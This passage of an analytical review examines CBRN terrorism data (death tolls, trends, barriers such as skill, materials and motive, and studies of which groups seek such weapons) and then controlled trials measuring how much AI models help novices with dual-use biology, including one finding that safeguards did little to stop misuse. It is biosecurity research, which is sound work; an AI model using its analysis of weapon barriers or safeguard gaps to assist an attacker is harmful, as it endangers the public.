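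The same database has information on the education of 148 people, of whom 105 had studied at university, 54 of them at postgraduate level. It has no information on the schooling of the other 393. The figures may overstate how educated the whole group was, because a journalist is more likely to mention that a poisoner had a doctorate than that he lacked one. Binder concludes that CBRN perpetrators generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

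### How many people died

Researchers using the same database have reported very different death tolls. Binder reports 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries between 1990 and 2024. Tin and colleagues report 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries over a shorter period ending in 2020, so attacks after 2020 cannot explain why their count is higher.

The two totals probably differ because they measure different things. Binder counts people who died from "CBRN effects". Tin's team used the database's figures for total fatalities, which presumably include people killed by the blast or by gunfire in the same incident. In al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombings, for example, explosions caused most of the 115 deaths that Johnston lists. But even if Binder left out all 115, that would explain only about a quarter of the 434-death gap. Either many other attacks combined poison with conventional weapons, or START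 has revised some of its death tolls since Tin's team downloaded the data. Binder's figure is the better measure of the harm done by the agents themselves.

Both totals are uncertain because a few doubtful incidents affect them greatly. Tin's figures imply about 228 deaths in Cambodia, nearly a quarter of their worldwide total. (The paper gives Cambodia 22 events in one place, but its percentages fit 19, which is also Binder's number.) Ackerman and Jacome count a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge, with hundreds of casualties, among the three incidents that have come closest to a true attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but they say that either the attackers' intentions or the number of casualties is in doubt in all three. If Binder's 546 deaths also include the Cambodian ones, one poorly documented war accounts for a large share of the known deaths from CBRN terrorism.

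The injury totals depend on how many people START counted as injured in the Tokyo subway attack. More than 5,500 people sought care or later received compensation. If START had counted them all, only about 300 injuries would remain for the rest of the world over 35 years, and al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine attacks alone injured more than that. START must therefore have used a much lower number for Tokyo. Ackerman and Jacome, who both worked at START, put the Tokyo injuries at "more than 1,000", which is close to the number of people with clear physical effects.

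Tin and colleagues give an average of 2.22 deaths per chemical "attack", but they divided 965 deaths by 434 events, many of which were plots in which nobody released anything. Dividing the same deaths by the 237 chemical attacks in Binder's data would give about four, although the 965 deaths probably include many caused by explosions. The two errors in Tin's average, too many deaths and too many attacks, largely cancel out. Across all agents, Binder's totals give 1.9 deaths and about 21 injuries per attack.

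Tin's figure of 0.15 deaths per biological attack comes from the same method, dividing 19 deaths by 123 events. Dividing by Binder's 28 biological attacks instead would give about 0.7. The anthrax letters caused five of the 19 deaths.

Of the 284 attacks Binder counts, 191, or two-thirds, caused no known deaths from the agent. Another 65 did cause known deaths, and the number of deaths is unknown for the other 28. Binder gives the 65 as 31.3 percent of all attacks, but it is 23 percent, and 31.3 percent would be 89 attacks, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. If 65 is right, the fatal attacks killed an average of about eight people each. The 28 unknown cases probably would not add many deaths. If they were as deadly on average as the other 256 attacks, they would add about 60 to the total.

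### Compared with bombs, guns and ordinary crime

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed more than five times as many people as CBRN agents are known to have killed in all 284 attacks in START's data. Terrorists also rarely use CBRN weapons. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (2021) found 390 CBRN incidents in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2018. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* reports that the database lists more than 200,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds up to 2020, so about one in 500 involved a CBRN agent.

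The death toll from CBRN attacks is low more because there were few attacks than because the average attack killed few people. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* found 779 attacks of all kinds, with 1,123 deaths, or 1.4 per attack, compared with START's 1.9 per CBRN attack. The worldwide average for all attacks is probably higher than East Asia's, since the region saw little of the fighting in which terrorists elsewhere killed the most people. Still, many ordinary bombings also kill nobody, and the total of 546 deaths does not show that a chemical attack is usually much less deadly than a bomb.

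Chemical weapons stand out for the number of people they injure. In the East Asian data, attackers used explosives 18 times as often as chemicals, but the three attacks with the most casualties were all chemical, and no other attack killed or injured more than 200 people. The 5,500 injuries listed for the Tokyo attack are about 60 percent of the region's total over half a century, while its deaths are about 1 percent. Even if only 1,000 of those injuries were genuine poisonings, the Tokyo attack would still have injured more people than any other in the region.

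START's criminal database lists 71 events, of which 48 were attacks. It records 64 known deaths and at least 3,180 injuries, or 1.3 deaths and 66 injuries per attack. Criminals killed somewhat fewer people per attack than ideological groups did, but injured about three times as many.

Individuals were responsible for 87 percent of the criminal events. Every biological case involved a toxin, usually ricin. The United States accounts for 62 percent of the events, which Binder again attributes mainly to its open court records.

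Many of these attackers did not intend to hurt a crowd. Some wanted to damage an employer or a business rival and released a chemical where the public would breathe it. Binder attributes some of the largest casualty counts to their ignorance or indifference. Between 2015 and 2017, for example, a criminal group released an irritant gas in Hawaiian nightclubs five times. A long trial never established how many people were injured, so the total of 3,180 is too low.

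Ideological events have declined, and START has found no more than ten a year since 2017. It has also found about seven criminal events a year, without trying to be comprehensive. In recent years, then, someone who used or sought a CBRN agent may have been about as likely to be a criminal as a terrorist.

### Is the decline real?

Chemical attacks have also become rarer in the Global Terrorism Database, which has its own inclusion rules and covers a longer period. In *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025) found that chemical incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. They asked whether the fall was genuine and considered the pandemic as a cause, but noted that the fall had begun well before 2020.

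Their statistics make the decline look more orderly than it was. They fitted one line to the years 1970 to 2015 and another to 2016 to 2021, and a line that starts at the highest point in the series is almost bound to slope downwards. Nearly half of all the chemical incidents they found in the Middle East and North Africa took place in 2016 and 2017. What the second line mostly shows is the defeat of the Islamic State. (The paper's casualty figures are not usable. It reports 44 deaths in total, but its own table includes a single attack that killed 200 people.)

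The long upward trend the paper reports before 2016 also seems to conflict with the decline Binder reports since about 2000. This may be partly because only Binder's figures include plots. START has also changed how it collects data for the Global Terrorism Database several times, most recently in 2012, and warns users that some differences between periods reflect those changes. An increase measured across several collection methods is weak evidence that attacks really increased.

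Late discoveries will probably raise the totals for recent years, but not by enough to remove the decline. Even if all 48 of the events that separate Tin's total from POICN's were old cases found late, they would come to fewer than two for each year of the record. More of them would presumably fall in the latest years, which researchers had had the least time to investigate, but START would need to find a great many more to bring the years since 2017 back to earlier levels. Researchers can also now find a local news story from almost anywhere within hours, whereas many minor incidents of the early 1990s appeared only in newspapers that nobody has put online. This suggests that START has missed more of the early cases than the late ones, in which case the true decline since the 1990s is steeper than the recorded one.

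The few recent attacks are hard to interpret. Every attack in Binder's data since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia, during a war in which each government had reasons to accuse the other of using poison. Outsiders often cannot tell whether saboteurs or partisans in that war were acting on a government's orders, so some of these cases may not belong in a record of attacks by non-state actors.

The decline in attacks since 2017 is probably real, though much of it is due to the end of one group's campaign. The evidence for a fall in plots is weaker, because security services can keep foiled plots secret for years, which they can rarely do with gas attacks.

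## Why attacks were rare and seldom killed many

Researchers have five main explanations for this record. Few violent groups wanted mass death, and those that did could usually come closer to it with bombs. Most lacked the skill to make an effective CBRN weapon. Governments guarded the most dangerous materials, and police stopped many plots. All five are partly true, but each applies to some weapons more than others. For example, a lack of skill helps explain why Aum's germ attacks hurt nobody, but not why so few people have attacked anyone with a common industrial chemical.

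### How many attackers wanted mass death

Many of the attackers in START's data had limited aims. Anti-abortion activists wanted to close clinics, and insurgents often wanted to harass soldiers. Some criminals also showed restraint. The gang that released an irritant gas in Hawaiian nightclubs had access, through a company it controlled, to a chemical that Binder calls considerably more dangerous. It used the irritant, presumably because it wanted to disrupt a rival's business rather than kill customers.

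Other groups may want the fear that surrounds these weapons more than the deaths they cause. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) argues that CBRN weapons appeal to groups that crave publicity, because the public tends to mistake any attack with poison or radiation for one with a weapon of mass destruction. Such a group can get publicity from a crude device, but breaking the taboo on these weapons may repel its own supporters and provoke heavy reprisals.

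A lack of motive can't explain the whole record. The leaders of Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all approved of killing on a large scale, yet none of the three groups achieved it with these weapons.

### Why bombs were usually the better choice

The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation that studies extremist groups, argues in its paper *CBRN Terrorism* that there have been few attempts because an advanced weapon poses enormous financial and technical problems, and past attacks achieved too little to make the effort look worthwhile. It thinks only the best-organised groups, such as Lebanon's Hezbollah, could obtain such a weapon, possibly with a government's help.

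Binder found that 12 of 32 abandoned CBRN plots led to a conventional plot, which supports this account. The true number may be higher, since he counts only confirmed cases. He also raises the possibility that many successful conventional attackers had first considered a CBRN weapon, though nobody has tested this. Someone who read about poisons, lost interest and then carried out a bombing would normally appear only in the records of bombings.

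One of Binder's examples is a couple in Britain who planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then turned to a home-made bomb. The woman had a master's degree in pharmacy, so she knew far more chemistry than most plotters. Police arrested them before they could use either weapon.

In 2017, two brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, changed weapons twice while taking instructions from an Islamic State controller in Syria. They first planned a chemical attack, then dropped it and tried to hide a bomb in luggage on a passenger flight that July, but the bomb never got onto the plane. The controller steered them back to a chemical attack, but police arrested them two weeks after the failed bombing. A court later sentenced them to 40 and 36 years in prison.

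The brothers' choices seem to have depended on what was easiest at the time. The Islamic State had shipped bomb parts to them in Australia, but they had to make the chemical weapon themselves, with advice from abroad. They returned to the chemical plan only after the bomb plot failed. Police said the brothers were still a long way from a working chemical device when they were arrested.

If governments make CBRN weapons harder to get, some plotters may switch to bombs, which are more likely to work. Binder suggests that a government might sometimes do better not to push a plotter away from a CBRN plan if the plan will probably fail and the police have a good chance of discovering it first, although few officials would want to defend that decision in public.

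It is harder to tell from the 12 switches which weapons the plotters preferred. Some may have thought a bomb was the better weapon, while others may have wanted to use poison but couldn't make it. START's figures don't separate the two groups, and Binder wants more research on how terrorists choose their weapons. The distinction matters because plotters who switched only because they lacked skill might not have done so with competent help.

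### Policing and controls on materials

Police work partly explains why attacks were rare, but it probably explains little of the low death toll. START records 309 events that never reached attempted use, and the plotters are known to have abandoned only 32 of them. The other 277 include plots that police stopped, plans that failed on their own and cases that never got beyond groundwork. If all 277 had gone ahead and been as deadly, on average, as the 284 attacks that did, the total would be 561 attacks and about 1,080 deaths over 35 years, which is still low.

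That estimate would be badly wrong if police had stopped even one plot capable of killing thousands. Jordanian officials said the 2004 truck-bomb plot could have killed tens of thousands, but outside specialists doubted it. The estimate also leaves out deterrence, which interrupted Aum's work and may have kept other groups from starting.

When Wesley McCann wrote *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* (2021), using START's POICN data, nobody had examined foiled plots as a group or asked why the authorities succeeded in stopping them.

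Controls on materials are a plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks, but there is less evidence that they shaped the rest of the record. In *C, B, R, or N*, Tishler (2013) tested the common assumption that terrorists use whatever local industry makes available. She examined whether countries with a large chemical industry relative to their pharmaceutical industry had more chemical incidents relative to biological ones. The data covered 1,431 incidents in 90 countries between 1990 and 2011 and came from the Monterey WMD Terrorism Database, which is separate from START's.

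Across all 1,431 incidents, local industry predicted which type of weapon people chose. But 777 of the incidents were hoaxes or pranks, and when Tishler analysed the serious incidents separately, neither the size of an industry nor the strength of regulation predicted the choice. Local industry mattered more to the hoaxers. Tishler's explanation is that hoaxers want to be believed, so they imitate a weapon that someone in their country could plausibly have obtained, while serious attackers look for the weapon they want.

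This is weak evidence that controls don't work. The study estimated the size of each industry from exports, which leave out whatever a country makes and uses at home. One of its two measures of regulation gave each country a single score for the whole period, based on how well the country had carried out Resolution 1540, which the Security Council didn't adopt until 2004. The data included only people who had already chosen a CBRN weapon or hoax, so the study could not detect people whom controls had discouraged from trying at all.

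Some groups had dangerous material within reach and did not use it. The Islamic State held Mosul for three years but, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism*, never touched the radioactive sources in the city. Its fighters may not have known about them, may have been afraid to handle them, or may have seen no use for them.

### Skills that written instructions do not convey

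Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, scholars of biological weapons, make the fullest case that skill is the main barrier. They argue that analysts focus too much on equipment, organisms and published research, which are fairly easy to count, and too little on tacit knowledge, which people usually have to learn in person.

For *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel interviewed the scientists in New York State who built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. She found that they had depended on craft skills that their laboratory had built up over many years and that readers could not learn from their paper. Many commentators had concluded from the experiment that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel accused American intelligence agencies of assuming that better biotechnology leads more or less automatically to better weapons.

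Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) puts more weight on organisation. She compared Aum's programme with those of several governments, including the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq and South Africa. She argues that much of the knowledge a programme needs belongs to teams rather than individuals, so it can disappear when people leave or stop talking to each other. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the work took years even though the staff had written instructions and experienced colleagues from older sites.

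Her argument implies that secrecy makes it harder for a team to learn, because a group hiding from the police has to keep its people apart, avoid hiring openly and move when it feels threatened. Aum fits this description very well. The Sydney cell fits it to a lesser degree, since its controller could send advice from Syria but couldn't correct the brothers' mistakes in person.

This argument has limits. Governments wanted large quantities of a reliable military weapon, but a terrorist might settle for much less. The need for tacit knowledge also doesn't protect against insiders, who may already have it.

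The main reply is that newer tools and services reduce the skill a person needs. A laboratory can now buy things it once had to make and pay specialist firms for work its own staff once had to learn. Harmouch (2026) argues in *The Washington Quarterly* that the technical barriers that "once confined WMD to state actors" are eroding. Binder and Ackerman also expect new technologies to make acquisition easier, and write in *CBRN Terrorism* that the chance of a true mass-casualty attack might rise over time.

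*Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* concluded in 2016 that technical barriers still left a gap between what was possible in theory and what groups could do in practice, although six types of group might increasingly be able to acquire the relevant knowledge and skills.

The disagreement is largely about where the difficulty lies. If novices fail because of one or two hard procedures, a product or service that replaces those procedures could help them a great deal. Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel think the difficulty is spread throughout the work, in noticing that something has gone wrong, working out why, and making the separate steps fit together. In that case, a new tool would remove one problem and leave the others.

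The record so far supports them. Biotechnology became much cheaper and easier between 1990 and 2024, yet START has found no attack with a living organism since 2011. This isn't conclusive, because it could also be that few capable people tried. Services can also create new opportunities for control. Harmouch recommends worldwide standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and more effort to disrupt procurement. These measures would make sense only if groups still had to rely on outside suppliers.

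### What the statistical studies found

Several researchers have used statistics to study how groups that seek CBRN weapons differ from those that don't, but they have had few cases to work with.

The economists Kate Ivanova and Todd Sandler published two of the first studies, in 2006 and 2007. They used Monterey data for 1988 to 2004, excluding hoaxes, ordinary crimes and threats by people who had no agent. To explain how many CBRN incidents a country experienced, they used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. According to Tishler's summary, wealthy democracies with a strong rule of law had more incidents, as did countries with more corruption. Past incidents were the best predictor of future ones.

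Ivanova and Sandler's findings fit the idea that terrorists who have done the initial work of developing a weapon will use it again. But the bursts of attacks by Aum and others would produce the same pattern even if nobody else learned anything from them. Democracies also have a freer press, so more of their incidents become public. The 2007 study found that religious cults were especially likely to use CBRN weapons, but that finding is really about Aum. Tishler points out that only 28 of the study's 314 cases involved cults, and that Aum was responsible for 27 of them.

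*Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) compared organisations instead of countries and found more interest in CBRN weapons among groups that had allies and were based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. Allies can pass on materials and expertise, as well as arguments that make a taboo weapon seem acceptable. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting* adds that larger organisations were more likely to seek the weapons and inexperienced ones were less likely to use or try to use them. Religious ideology made no significant difference.

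The two sets of results on democracy don't necessarily conflict. Ivanova and Sandler counted incidents by the country where they happened, while Asal and colleagues looked at where each organisation was based, and a group based in a dictatorship can attack a democracy.

McCann, by contrast, found in regressions covering 1990 to 2016 that religious groups were more likely to seek CBRN weapons, even when chemical weapons were excluded. Wealth and regime type explained almost nothing. Countries with more ethnic diversity had somewhat less CBRN activity, for reasons that are unclear.

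Part of the disagreement comes from how attackers are classified. McCann counted anti-abortion attackers as religious, whereas other researchers had put them in a separate "single-issue" category. With this change, McCann found that many earlier results lost support. The same decision would add 22 attacks to the religious total in START's data. Because those attacks were mostly chemical, they can't explain the result for non-chemical weapons, so the link with religion doesn't come only from classification.

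McCann's follow-up, *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism*, found that the strongest predictors were acting alone, having an Islamist ideology and living in a country with little ethnic diversity. The result for acting alone may partly reflect the openness of American courts.

Two more studies looked only at insurgents. *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015) used data on groups that had fought a government between 1998 and 2012, in conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in one or more of those years. Groups that sought CBRN weapons tended to be deadly, well connected and based in wealthy countries. In 2023, Asal and colleagues followed 140 insurgent groups year by year over the same period. Allies and national wealth were again linked to seeking CBRN weapons, but the number of people a group had killed no longer was, nor was its size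 or age.

In the 2023 study, groups were more likely to engage in CBRN activity if they had attacked a cultural site in the previous year, as the Islamic State did when it destroyed ancient ruins at Palmyra. For a group with no allies, the estimated chance was less than 1 percent without such an attack and almost 6 percent with one. It was nearly 50 percent for a group that had attacked a cultural site and had more than ten allies. Asal and colleagues think the same willingness to break taboos lies behind both kinds of behaviour. This is plausible, but only eight groups had attacked cultural sites, so a few more cases could change the 50 percent figure a great deal.

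| Study | What it compared | Religious ideology | Wealth or development | Type of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanova and Sandler (2006, 2007) | Countries, 1988–2004 | Cults more likely, but nearly all cases were Aum | More incidents in richer countries | More incidents in democracies |
| Asal and colleagues (2012) | Terrorist organisations | No significant effect | No significant effect of technological development | More interest in authoritarian countries |
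| McCann | Terrorist actors, 1990–2016 | More likely | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Asal and colleagues (2023) | 140 insurgent groups, 1998–2012 | No significant effect | More likely in richer countries | No significant effect |

With so little agreement, none of these studies is a good basis for a watch list. The effect of alliances has the most consistent support, but the three studies that found it share several authors, and two of them used the same data.

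### Why predicting pursuit is not predicting success

Predicting which groups will seek CBRN weapons does not show which can get them. START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* reports that the traits linked to pursuit in the 2015 study "did not necessarily relate" to a group's ability to acquire a weapon.

The chance that a group obtains a weapon is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose some trait raises the chance of trying from 1 percent to 6 percent, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The chance of obtaining a weapon then rises sixfold, from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent, but nine in ten groups that try still fail. A model that estimates only how likely groups are to try cannot be used to predict which of those attempts will fail.

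The same trait can even raise one chance and lower the other, as Asahara's hold over his followers did in Aum. *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, proposes that a group needs leaders who want the weapon, access to material and the technical ability to use it. Studies of pursuit mostly measure whether leaders want the weapon. None of the regressions was designed to predict how many people an attack would kill.

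### What the deadliest cases had in common

The worst attacks depended on different advantages. Aum and the Islamic State had money, staff and years to work. The sender of the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right, had an insider's access instead. Insider access is also common in START's criminal cases, where some people diverted materials from work and others used their position to carry out the attack. Binder finds that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. Among perpetrators whose background START could establish, the most common field was medicine, including pharmacology.

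Attackers who don't care who gets hurt also cause more casualties. Someone who wants to poison one person will usually stop there, but someone who wants to punish an employer by harming its customers has no obvious point at which to stop. Binder finds that attacks of the second kind are much more likely to cause large numbers of casualties. The Islamic State's leaders went further at Taza Khurmatu and set out to injure as many civilians as they could.

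The 12 lone criminals who killed 203 people are the hardest cases to reconcile with the idea that skill determines how deadly an attack is. Binder judges from public reports that all but one probably lacked an advanced education, yet they killed about 17 people each on average, compared with fewer than two per attack in START's ideological record.

That comparison exaggerates their success, because START selected these 12 for the number of people they killed. Of the 136 lone criminals in its database, the other 124 each killed fewer than five people, if any. Formal education is also an imperfect measure of skill, since someone may learn to handle a dangerous substance at work without going to university.

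The cases still show that a person can kill a dozen people with poison without being a scientist, but not that such a person could kill thousands. Since all 12 killed at least five people, none of them can have killed more than 148, fewer than Timothy McVeigh killed with a truck bomb. Skill seems to affect how many people a poisoner can kill more than whether they can kill at all.

### Different barriers for different weapons

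The Combating Terrorism Center identifies obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, not designing the warhead, as the critical obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Even a group with an excellent design cannot build a weapon without one of these materials.

Radiological weapons don't fit this explanation, because the material is much easier to find. The main barrier was probably a lack of interest, since an ordinary bomb would kill most of the same people with less trouble.

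Aum's failures suggest that knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons, at least those that use living organisms. Some toxins require much less skill, which helps explain why criminals with no scientific training so often choose ricin.

The main obstacle to a chemical attack depends on the chemical. Making nerve agents takes trained chemists and a place to work. With simple industrial chemicals, the obstacle is mostly a lack of motive. Millions of people handle dangerous chemicals at work, and many of them could hurt someone if they wanted to. Yet START's data include only about seven chemical attacks a year worldwide. Regulation and policing must have prevented some others, but the number is so small mainly because very few people want to poison strangers for a cause, and most of those who want to kill for one can find an easier way.

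## Experiments on how much AI helps novices

If most people can't make a biological weapon because they lack the skill, an AI system that supplied the skill could make it easier. Researchers test this by measuring "uplift", which is how much better a person performs with AI than the same person would with other available resources. A person who has tried a task once is no longer new to it, so experimenters compare two similar groups, ideally formed at random. One group gets AI and the internet, while the other gets only the internet. Graders score the results, preferably without knowing who was in which group.

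The comparison group matters because a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who would have found the textbook anyway. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in an April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This comparison measures how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do, but not how much one new model adds to those already on sale.

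Researchers can't ask people to build weapons, so they score written plans, answers to difficult questions, or laboratory work with harmless materials. Many trials also remove the model's safeguards, so the model may help participants more than it would help a member of the public.

### From toxic molecules to attack plans

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and co-authors showed that a model built to discover drugs could propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules within hours. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite the study as a warning that people can use a beneficial tool for harm. Specialists ran the model and nobody had to make or use anything, so the study did not test how much AI helps novices. The plotters in START's data mostly wanted well-known poisons, so a longer list of candidates would have helped them little.

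A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then raised the same worry about chatbots, which answered students' questions about potential pandemic pathogens. Controlled studies were less alarming. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. In 2024 RAND compared attack plans teams wrote with and without AI and found no significant difference in their viability.

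The models soon improved, and developers began to repeat such tests before releasing new models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a controlled trial on people, apparently not counting OpenAI's older study. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Trials this small can detect a very large effect but easily miss a moderate one.

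### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

The largest test of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from fields outside biology. They used harmless substitutes to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

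The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and did not let them ask anyone else for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

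Only nine people completed the three core tasks: four in the group with AI (5.2 percent of that group) and five in the group without it (6.6 percent). This difference is no evidence that AI made people less likely to succeed, since two more successes would have given the AI group the higher success rate.

AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the internet group. AI users also finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

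More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, although the task depends on tacit knowledge and the researchers had expected novices to struggle. This counts against the strongest version of Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel's argument. However, they place much of the difficulty in making the separate steps work together, and very few participants got through even the core tasks.

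Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the AI group, 40 percent never gave a model a picture of their work.

### What so few successes can hide

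Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and superforecasters predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. The researchers and the forecasters both overestimated how many novices would finish, and both expected AI to more than double the completion rate.

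Because so few people finished, the trial was much less sensitive than its designers intended. They calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, an important change if it also applied to people planning an attack.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies in that range.

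Suppose 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at some task without AI. The best estimate is that 28 would succeed with it, with an interval of 15 to 52. AI might therefore slightly reduce the success rate or more than double it. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. Their result is good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect for these models and tasks, but much weaker evidence that the effect is negligible.

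Completion rates also don't distinguish someone who nearly finished from someone who never started. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI had completed each of 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task follow one another and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead. Still, it suggests that AI helped people to begin and to get further. Some of them might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

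### Computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only on a computer. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, used eight sets of difficult biology problems. In some, participants had to identify several correct answers, and others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

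The abstract reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it. That figure is an odds ratio, meaning that the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high with AI. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the benefit was clear even at the lower end.

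Novices with AI also beat specialists on three of the four problem sets that both attempted. The specialists had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may favor the novices.

On most sets, however, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 percent and assisted novices scored 25 percent. The novices were presumably discarding some correct answers or asking the wrong questions. But assisted novices did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

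AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology problems, where novices scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, which lay in finding the right source. However, an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result hard to interpret. If the researchers are right, how much AI helps novices depends heavily on whether they could have found the right material without it.

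The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, and each switched between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience in testing AI models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards of the time did little to prevent misuse. But a participant who doesn't mention a difficulty may still have had one, and an exam question about biology is less likely to set off a filter than an open request for help making a weapon.

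### Why both results can be true

One trial tested people on computer-based problems and the other on laboratory work. A computer-based problem is finished once someone submits an answer, and these models are best at producing text and code. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the advice by hand and recognise when something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and they warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies.

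Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory. Zhang's AI users were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were completely certain. A confident mistake loses one mark on a test, but in Hong's trial it could spoil days of work, and a novice might not know which step to repeat. A September 2026 system card from Anthropic describes the same weakness in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Users who knew enough to challenge the model's errors tended to catch them, while others carried them into later work.

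Part of the gap between the two trials' results comes from how well their internet groups did. In Zhang's trial, only 5 percent of the internet group's answers were correct, which left room for a very large improvement. In Hong's trial, 55 percent of the internet group grew cells successfully, so even an AI group in which everyone succeeded would have done only 1.8 times as well on that task. The core tasks had more room for improvement, but too few people finished them to estimate AI's effect precisely.

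Zhang's finding that models often do better alone also helps to explain the difference. Novices working on a computer could submit the model's answer, but Hong's participants had to do the physical work themselves. Laboratory automation might eventually narrow this gap, and Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model wrote working instructions for a laboratory robot. They also cite a reply to Hong's trial arguing that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated, because current models can give accurate guidance through a difficult virology procedure. However, that is evidence about the quality of the advice, and Hong's trial was designed to test whether novices can use it.

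### How far the trials apply to a real attacker

Both trials mainly used models from the first half of 2025, and models have improved since then. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, virologists score about 22 percent in their own specialities. The best model scored 44 percent when the test was published in 2025, and Anthropic reports 58 percent for Mythos 5.1. It is unclear how much this improvement would help a novice, because the models in Hong's trial had also done very well on such tests.

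Hong's participants differed from terrorists in ways that could make the estimate too low. They earned an hourly wage, with a bonus for finishing, and were not allowed to study at home. They had eight weeks to work and four hours of training in using AI. A committed terrorist could work for longer and might learn to use AI better.

But the trial also made several things easier by providing a safe, equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, simplifying some of the work, and not requiring anyone to combine the separate tasks. Participants also had no reason to hide what they were doing. Someone who completed the core tasks would therefore still be far from having a weapon, and the trial cannot show whether AI would help with the parts it left out.

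The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### Newer trials by Anthropic

Anthropic has continued to run trials on newer models, but mostly with trained scientists rather than novices. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders checked each plan for 18 flaws, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

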